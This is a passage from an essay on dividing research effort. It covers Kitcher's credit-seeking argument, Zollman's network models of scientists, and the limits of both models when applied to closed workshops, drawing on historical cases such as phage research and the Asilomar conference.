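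A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that exactly one of two approaches can solve a problem. Everyone agrees that approach A is the right one with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Each researcher on the right approach has a 50% chance of finding the solution, independently of the others. If all ten researchers in the field choose A, the chance of a solution is

0.6 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.60

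If seven choose A and three choose B, it is

0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁷) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5³) ≈ 0.95

Seven people working on A are nearly certain to find the solution if A is the right approach, so the last three add almost nothing. But a researcher who cares only about being on the right approach will still choose A.

Kitcher's answer was that scientists also want credit. If nine people are already working on A, a tenth who joins them has about a 6% chance of getting the credit, but would have a 20% chance working alone on B. The lecture notes *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarise his view as being that scientists who seek fame may produce more successful science than those who seek only truth. Zollman dislikes that this solution depends on people working on theories they think are wrong. In his model, everyone pursues the theory that seems best to them, and they stay spread across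 different theories because they have seen different results.

Kitcher's argument also applies to a workshop's list of priorities. A list that ranks A first may be correct about A and still do harm if every guest and funder acts on it. A workshop is also a good place to prevent this, because guests can see one another's plans and agree to divide the work. A funder can do the same from outside, as Open Philanthropy partly did with its larger grant to MIRI in 2017.

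### How well the models fit a closed workshop

During a workshop, the guests are close to a complete network, because everyone can hear everyone else. If the rest of the field then follows the guests' work and the guests ignore everyone else's, the guests become something like a Royal Family. The guest list also determines which beliefs the group starts with. In Zollman's example of the four researchers, if an organiser had invited only the two sceptics, nobody in the group would ever have tried the new treatment.

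Links in these models last as long as the simulation runs, but workshop guests go home after a few days. People who meet once and then work separately for a year may keep more diverse approaches than a complete network would. Real scientists can also be stubborn, as Solomonoff was about induction, and one such person is enough to keep an approach alive.

A more serious difficulty is that the models assume much of what a young field lacks. Zollman admits it is questionable to assume that everyone knows how well the old method works and the few possible success rates of the new one. The scientists he models also agree on what counts as a success, so they can add their results together. Phage researchers could not have done this before their treaty, and even afterwards they would have learned nothing about lysogeny from data on the seven approved phages, however much they pooled.

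The models also explain only one kind of mistake, in which a group gives up a good option after an unlucky run of results. They cannot explain the neglect of neural nets after *Perceptrons* or the appeal of the comma-less code, because more trials would not have corrected either mistake unless someone had first asked a different question.

Models that let agents reason more only partly solve this problem. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) notes that evidence in the standard model provides at best a very limited kind of argument. Hallgren and colleagues let their agents hold two theories at once, but the agents cannot invent a third or change how either one works. No agent in any of these simulations can object that the group is asking the wrong question, as Science for the People tried to do at Asilomar.
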